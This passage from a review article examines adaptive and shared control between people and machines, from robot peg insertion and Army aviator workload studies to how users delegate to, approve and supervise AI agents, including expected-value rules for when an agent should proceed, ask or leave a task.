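α = 1 − probability that the machine fails

Here α is the level of automation, which ranges from 0 when the person has full control to 1 when the machine does. The machine is unlikely to hit anything while it is far from the surface, but an error in the assumed position becomes dangerous as the peg gets close. If that error has a standard deviation of 10 mm, the formula gives the machine about 98% of the control at 20 mm from the expected surface, 84% at 10 mm and 50% at the expected surface. The controller also pulls the person's hand towards the machine's path. This pull weakens as α falls, so the person can feel when the machine's path is less certain.

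The machine alone failed more often than it succeeded once the hole was more than 6 mm from its expected position. With shared control, all 70 attempts succeeded, including those with the hole 30 mm away, at least five times the machine's error tolerance. The average time rose by 28%, from 4.52 to 5.79 seconds. Control sometimes switched rapidly between the person and the machine when they disagreed and the peg was near the surface, but smoothing changes in α over about a tenth of a second stopped this.

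Owan and colleagues tested only one person, who already knew the system. They did not test that person working without the machine, so the experiment doesn't show whether blending is better than handing over control near the hole.

A more basic limitation is that the formula takes account of the machine's chance of failing but not the person's. This worked here because the camera showed the person where the hole was. In general, though, it is the same error as rejecting an algorithm for missing a performance goal without asking whether one's own forecasts would miss it more often. A better rule would compare the two. Suppose the machine's typical error is 10 mm, the person's is 2 mm, and the errors are independent. The best weight for the machine is then

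2² ÷ (2² + 10²) ≈ 0.04

If dust on the camera raises the person's error to 20 mm, the machine's weight should rise to 20² ÷ (20² + 10²) = 0.8, even though the machine's error is still 10 mm.

Owan and colleagues' formula for several possible failures is also unsafe. It multiplies the failure probabilities and subtracts the result from 1. With a 20% chance that the hole is in the wrong place and a 10% chance that the planned path is faulty, it gives the machine 98% of the control, which is the chance that the two failures don't both happen. But if either failure would ruin the job, the machine's chance of success is only 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%.

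### When the person is overloaded and the machine is uncertain

Each of these two approaches suggests a simple rule, and the rules can conflict.

| | Machine likely to be right | Machine uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Person has attention to spare** | Either can do the task | Give the person more control |
| **Person is overloaded** | Automate more | The rules conflict |

The conflict is probably common, because the same conditions can cause both problems. Haze makes tracking more demanding for an aviator and may also hide the target from the machine's cameras. A system that followed only the first rule would then take over when it performed worst, and one that followed only the second would hand over the task when the aviator had the least attention for it.

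Comparing the likely results is safer than giving either rule priority. Suppose that in haze the machine loses the target 40% of the time, an aviator who can concentrate on tracking loses it 30% of the time, and an overloaded aviator loses it 50% of the time. If those are the only options, the overloaded aviator should let the machine track, even though its tracking is uncertain.

Automating a different task may be better. If haze doesn't affect the fuel system, the machine can manage the fuel reliably while the aviator concentrates on the target and loses it only 30% of the time. The Army simulator's method selects the task that would relieve the aviator most, and it could be extended to account for how well the machine can do each task under the current conditions.

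When no task is safe to automate, the system can try to reduce the amount of work, for example by holding back unimportant alerts or delaying a checklist. A ground robot can slow down or stop, though an aircraft usually can't. The machine can also keep highlighting possible targets while the aviator steers, since its information can still be useful when its uncertainty is too high for it to act alone.

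If the machine can detect haze ahead, it should also warn the pilot early enough for them to finish other work. If the warning comes only when the machine fails, the pilot will take over a task that has already gone wrong.

A system must also avoid giving control to someone who isn't there to take it. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues, 2022) makes this the first rule in its system for a remote-controlled robot. A webcam shows whether the operator is looking at the control screen. When the operator looks away, the robot keeps control if it is already driving itself, and takes over if it is moving under the operator's control. The system checks the operator's attention before it assesses how well the robot is moving towards its goal. This order is sensible if the robot can drive safely,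 but a robot that is uncertain while its operator is absent would do better to stop.

### Proposals, overrides and limits set in advance

The person and the system can also share the decision about the level of automation. For example, the system can propose a change, which the person accepts or refuses. The person still makes the final decision, but the system detects when help is needed, a task that seemed to burden Bailey and colleagues' students.

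Vogl and colleagues compared proposed and imposed changes in automation with 24 Army aviators, who each did four ten-minute sessions. When the system proposed a change, the switch for that task turned red to suggest automating it or green to suggest taking it back. When the system imposed changes, aviators could neither refuse them nor make their own. In half the sessions, a panel displayed the estimated workload and the thresholds.

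| Average score | Proposed, no panel | Proposed, with panel | Imposed, no panel | Imposed, with panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the current state (0 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Understanding the wider situation (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Predicting what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Communications task (out of 100) | 62 | 77 | 48 | 41 |
| Workload (out of 100) | 61.8 | 59.9 | 61.1 | 62.2 |

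Aviators understood the situation much better when the system proposed changes. Part of this advantage may come from the questions, one of which was about which tasks had recently been automated, since people are more likely to remember a change they made themselves. But aviators were also significantly worse at reporting the current state of the system when it proposed changes, which complicates Vogl and colleagues' recommendation to use proposals to improve awareness.

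Asking aviators to approve changes in automation did not detectably increase their workload. Measured reliance on automation also did not differ detectably between proposed and imposed changes, so there is no sign that aviators refused much of the help. With 24 people, though, a moderate difference could have gone undetected. Aviators spent less time watching the automated fuel task when they had agreed to the change. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as greater trust, but trust ratings did not differ significantly. Aviators may have watched more closely when changes were imposed because the task could return to them at any moment.

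Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload and made aviators worse at multitasking and at predicting what would happen. But in the averages they report, prediction was better with the panel, and so was multitasking efficiency (0.76 to 0.83, compared with 0.62 to 0.64 without it). They reversed the sign of several measures for the analysis, which may explain some of the conflict. Until someone resolves it, this experiment is not good evidence for hiding the information.

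The study also lacks the comparison that matters most for under-use, a condition in which aviators received no proposals and had to decide everything themselves. It therefore can't show whether proposals lead people to use helpful automation more. Someone who distrusts a machine in haze may reject a proposal to use it for the same reason they would have switched it off.

In a second design, the system changes the level by default, but the person can override it. This should counter under-use more strongly, because people who never change the setting still receive the automation. It could cause over-use for the same reason. A default also works when the person is too busy to answer a proposal, but only if they notice the change in time to reverse it.

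When the operator and the robot can both change the level of automation, they may keep overriding each other. In Panagopoulos and colleagues' earlier system, an operator might take over to explore an interesting area, and the robot might treat the detour as poor driving and take control back. Their newer system tries to recognise when the operator is exploring, and leaves them in control. In a test with 13 people, average collisions fell from 1.23 with the earlier system to 0.23 with the new one, and the number of people who had no collisions rose from five to ten. Completion time did not differ significantly. The system with overrides worked better when it took account of what the operator was doing, but the test didn't compare overrides with proposals or with a robot that only the operator could switch.

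Panagopoulos and colleagues also mention a scheme in which either the operator or the machine can suggest a change of control, but the other must accept it. This would prevent such struggles, but it would fail if the operator were unconscious or the machine wrongly kept control. Vogl and colleagues would let the system impose changes in emergencies, such as an imminent collision, if it explains what it has done and the pilot can quickly take back control.

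The third design sets limits in advance. Before a flight, the crew might agree that the system can take over fuel management whenever workload is high, can take over tracking for at most 30 seconds without asking, and can never answer the radio. Vogl proposes a framework with similar limits, in which actions are restricted and reversible and there is a planned response for when the measurements become unreliable, but does not test it experimentally. Heard and colleagues' system also used thresholds fixed beforehand, but the designers chose them, and the experiment did not test whether users would have chosen well.

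If people set limits in advance, they can make the decision while they have attention to spare. This might also reduce under-use, because a pilot choosing a rule for a whole flight has less reason to gamble on being exactly on target at one moment. An experiment could test this by having people choose when to use automation either before a session or during it, with the same tasks and machine.

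## Whether the findings hold for AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A person might ask one to book a flight, cancel a subscription or write software. Handing work to an agent is like engaging an autopilot, because the person decides whether to rely on it before seeing the result. But an agent may also stop partway through and propose its next step, which the person can then judge as they would advice.

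### How an agent's work differs

Many jobs that people give to AI have no clear measure of success, unlike a tracking task, where anyone can measure how far off target the joystick was, or a forecast, which eventually proves right or wrong. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?*, interviewed 14 people who used ChatGPT to plan long-term goals, such as improving their health or learning a profession. They were uncertain about the task, such as where to start or whether the goal was feasible, and about the AI, because they could not tell whether its advice was credible or suited their circumstances. Overconfident advice sometimes made them less certain. ChatGPT only gave advice here, but people would probably have similar doubts about an agent that carried out the plan.

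The user may also be unable to judge the finished work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a technology company a coding agent and 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. Participants were told in the instructions that the data did not record who had left, so they needed a substitute measure. With no guidance beyond the instructions, the agent defined "leaving" using the same information that it then used to predict it. The model seemed about 90% accurate or better, but the figure was meaningless. Of the 15 participants who got as far as a model, 11 submitted one with this flaw without noticing it. Four of the 11 were experts, based on their own ratings of their experience and skill.

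An aviator can see when a tracker loses its target, but the failure these participants saw looked like a success. People revise their beliefs about an AI's accuracy too slowly even when they see its mistakes, and mistakes they don't notice can't prompt any revision. Over-use may therefore last longer with agents than with cockpit automation.

Another difference is that an agent can ask questions. A tracker follows whatever target the aviator gives it, but an agent may be unsure both what its user wants and how to do it. It can do most of a task and consult the person about the rest, so the choice is no longer only between person and machine.

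### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. The table applies them to planning a trip.

| User's role | How the work is divided | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user directs, and the agent acts on command | The user asks for a list of morning flights |
| Collaborator | Both plan and do the work, and the user can take over at any point | The agent drafts an itinerary and the user rewrites one day |
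| Consultant | The agent leads, and asks about the user's knowledge and preferences | The agent asks whether price or travel time matters more |
| Approver | The agent works alone until it gets stuck or reaches a risky step | The agent asks before paying |
| Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can watch or stop it | The user reads a log of the bookings |

Older scales mostly describe how much the machine does, while these five roles also describe how the person and the machine interact. Irons and colleagues found that a plain scale of levels leaves this interaction out. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risks of agents, adopts the five roles and calls for stricter controls as autonomy rises.

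The automation is adaptable if the user can switch between these roles during a task. An approver may also set limits in advance by specifying when the agent must ask. Feng and colleagues list open problems for each role, and for approvers the problem is how to keep people from losing interest and approving everything.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes two ways for an agent to involve the user. At a checkpoint, the agent always stops, for example before submitting a form. In escalation, the agent decides to stop because its confidence is low, the instructions conflict or the situation is outside its remit. Escalation is a form of adaptive automation triggered by the agent's assessment of its own limits.

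### What people say they would hand over, and what they do

How much people want an agent to do depends on the task. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI (*What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, 2026). For each of nine tasks from different areas of life, participants said how much they would want an AI to do if it could do the whole task. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it), the average was 2.40 for travel, 2.37 for communication and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. People also wanted more automation for tasks where they trusted the agent more, with a 0.47-point increase for each extra point of trust on a five-point scale.

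This link looks much stronger than the weak one between trust and actual use of automation. One likely reason is that the same people reported both their trust and their preferences in one questionnaire about an imagined agent. The question also assumed the AI could do the task, which removes some of the doubt about the machine that lowered use in other experiments. The survey didn't vary uncertainty, so the low figure for emotional support may reflect a wish for human understanding rather than uncertainty.

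Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and the person keeps some control. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". However, only 8.8% of the written answers mentioned keeping review, approval or the final decision, while 48.0% asked the AI to do the task or take action itself. Participants were describing how they wanted the AI to do the task, so some may have wanted control without mentioning it.

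People seem more willing to consult an AI than to let it act. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, showed 121 people three AI advisors responding to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for family. When participants then considered new tasks, they rejected all three advisors in 12% of choices if the advisor would only be consulted and in 38% if it would act on their behalf. This supports the idea that someone can want a machine's information while keeping control over what is done. The tasks were hypothetical, though, and the study does not show whether uncertainty widens the gap.

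People can also delegate differently from how they say they do. Ma and colleagues asked participants how involved they usually stay when working with AI, then rated their actual involvement on the same five-point scale. On average, the 12 novices rated themselves 1.08 points higher than the researchers did, while the eight experts rated themselves 0.12 points lower. The novices were describing their usual work, so the unfamiliar task may explain part of their gap.

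An unfamiliar task may lead some people to do more of the work themselves and others to do less. One data scientist, who trusted AI and normally read only an agent's summaries, said they would start more manually with an unfamiliar dataset to understand it. A designer who trusted AI less than anyone else in the study still relied on the agent because they didn't know how to do the work.

The designer's choice fits the rule that use depends on trust minus self-confidence, since their trust was low but their confidence in doing the task themselves was probably even lower. The rule leaves out the data scientist's reason, which is that people may do part of a task by hand so they can check the agent's work later. The study suggests these explanations, but with only 20 participants it can't confirm them.

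Participants who did more themselves tended to produce work that was less complete (ρ = −.59, where ρ is a correlation between rankings) but to understand it better (ρ = .73). Whether they under-used the agent depends on what the work was for. Finishing less in order to understand more may be reasonable for an analyst who must defend the model to a manager, but it may not be for someone who needs a rough draft.

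### When users step in

Involving the user does not reliably improve an agent's work. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six simulated tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, correct individual actions, do both or do neither.

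Many participants could not tell good plans from bad ones. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each of the three flawed plans, and 81% to 97% trusted each of the three good ones. Editing slightly improved one flawed plan, from 2.0 to about 2.4 on a five-point quality scale, but slightly lowered the average quality of each good plan, from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8.

Being able to correct the agent's actions helped most when the agent chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. About 22% of participants who could intervene got the right trip, compared with about 5% of those who could not. But across all six tasks, the four groups got between 47% and 56% of results right, with no significant difference between them. The agent used GPT-3.5, which is far behind today's models, so its error rate is out of date. Plausible mistakes may still be hard to spot, since the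 coding agent in Ma and colleagues' study used a much newer model.

People who thought a task was riskier trusted the plan less (ρ = −.29). This could mean that uncertainty makes people less willing to rely on an agent, but the riskier tasks were also the ones with flawed plans. Participants also had to use the agent, so the experiment measured their trust and performance, not whether they would choose to use it.

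Company records show more of what people do in their own work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses data from late 2025 and early 2026 on agents running on the company's Claude models. When outside customers used these agents, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Yet in Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, people interrupted the agent more often as tasks became more complex.

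These two trends would be compatible even if the products were the same. Suppose a person steps in three times during a task of 10 actions and six times during a task of 40. They intervene twice as many times on the longer task, but in 15% of its actions rather than 30%. Anthropic similarly suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

People supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience with it. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of the agent's work. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. Experienced users may also have attempted harder tasks,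 and some of the change may come from people adjusting the default setting, which requires approval and may never have suited them.

We can't conclude from these records that people hand over more when they are uncertain, because the records include only tasks that people gave to an agent. The records leave out any task that someone did alone because it seemed too uncertain. Anthropic also measured complexity, not uncertainty, and had Claude classify each action. Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Much of the work was programming, where people can test the result. Users might be slower to let an agent work independently in law or medicine, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

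### Proceed, ask or leave the task

An agent that can ask questions needs a rule for when to ask them. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes one for LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. LookOut used this estimate to decide whether to do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Horvitz argues that a system should act on its own only if acting has a higher expected value for the user than not acting.

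Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action. In this invented example, a wanted action is worth 1 and an unwanted one is worth −1. Asking subtracts 0.1 because it interrupts the user, and the delay lowers the value of a wanted action by another 0.1.

| Option | Value if the user wants the action | Value if not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 1 | −1 | 2*p* − 1 |
| Ask | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.9*p* − 0.1 |
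| Leave it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Proceeding is better than asking when 2*p* − 1 > 0.9*p* − 0.1, that is, when *p* is above about 0.82. Asking is better than leaving the task when *p* is above about 0.11. Suppose an airline cancels a flight and an agent could rebook it. If the agent is 95% sure that the user wants this, it should proceed. If it is 60% sure, it should ask, because asking is worth 0.44 and proceeding is worth 0.20. If it is 5% sure, it should do nothing.

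The thresholds depend on the loss assigned to each outcome. If an unwanted action carries a loss of 9 because the ticket is expensive and non-refundable, the agent should proceed only when *p* is above about 0.98. If the user is in a meeting and an interruption carries a loss of 0.4, the agent should ask only when *p* is between about 0.44 and 0.55. The rule resembles the one for deciding whether to check an alarm, except that here the agent decides whether to consult the person.

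The calculation assumes that the user answers correctly. Suppose the user approves every good action but also half of the bad ones. The expected value of asking falls to 1.4*p* − 0.6, and asking is best only when *p* is between about 0.43 and 0.67. The agent would then act without asking in some cases where it previously should have asked, because the answer is no longer worth the interruption.

When mistakes are serious, it is better for an agent to ask questions that the user can answer. Most participants in the employee study would probably have said yes if the agent had asked whether to continue with its model. They might have thought harder if the agent had pointed out that the data did not record who had left and asked them to choose how to define leaving. In Horvitz's rule, *p* reflects only uncertainty about what the user wants. An agent may know exactly what the user wants and still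 do it wrongly, and getting permission to proceed does not prevent such errors.

An agent can also do a smaller part of the task. When LookOut couldn't work out the exact day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the rest to the user. An agent could likewise prepare a payment without sending it.

### Asking only when there is a risk

In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which 450 people used an agent that wrote messages for them in a simulated group chat. One version asked the user to approve every message, another asked only when it detected sensitive information, and a third never asked.

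People trusted the selective agent more than the one that always asked, and worried less about their privacy. They also felt more in control, even though they approved fewer messages. Safin and Balta warned that too many requests for approval erode trust. They did not test this, but these results are consistent with it. Selective asking had no significant overall effect on people's willingness to use the agent, however, so this is another case in which trust and use did not change together.

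Zhang and colleagues also report that selective asking helped people notice when the agent revealed private information. When the agent asked selectively, 68% noticed, compared with 62% when it always asked and 58% when it never asked. Each group seems to have had about 50 people. If so, the difference between 68% and 62% is only about three people and could easily be due to chance.

The detector also missed about 61 of the 376 messages that revealed sensitive information, roughly one in six, and raised only three false alarms. An agent that asks only when it detects a problem would have sent the missed messages without asking. People who experienced a missed warning trusted the agent less.

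### When an agent reports its doubt

An agent can also report its confidence and leave the decision to the person. This could correct over-use by showing users which parts of the work were difficult. It could also cause under-use if people take over tasks that they do even worse than the agent does.

Suppose an agent gets 90% of easy steps and 60% of hard steps right, and a task has equal numbers of each. Its user expects to get 70% of either kind right. If the user knows only the agent's average of 75%, they leave everything to it, and 75% of the steps are right. If the agent reports that it is uncertain about the hard steps, the user takes those over. This raises the share of correct steps to 80% if the user does get 70% of the hard ones right, but lowers it to 70% if the user is overconfident and gets only 50% right. The agent's report is equally accurate in both cases, so a helpful display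 would also show how well the user does on similar steps.

In the experiments on vehicle missions and house prices, people relied less on a machine that reported low confidence, but those machines only gave advice. Zhang and colleagues tested a response to a detected privacy risk, not to an agent's confidence in its work. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The company cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and the records do not show whether its questions led people to hand over the right tasks.
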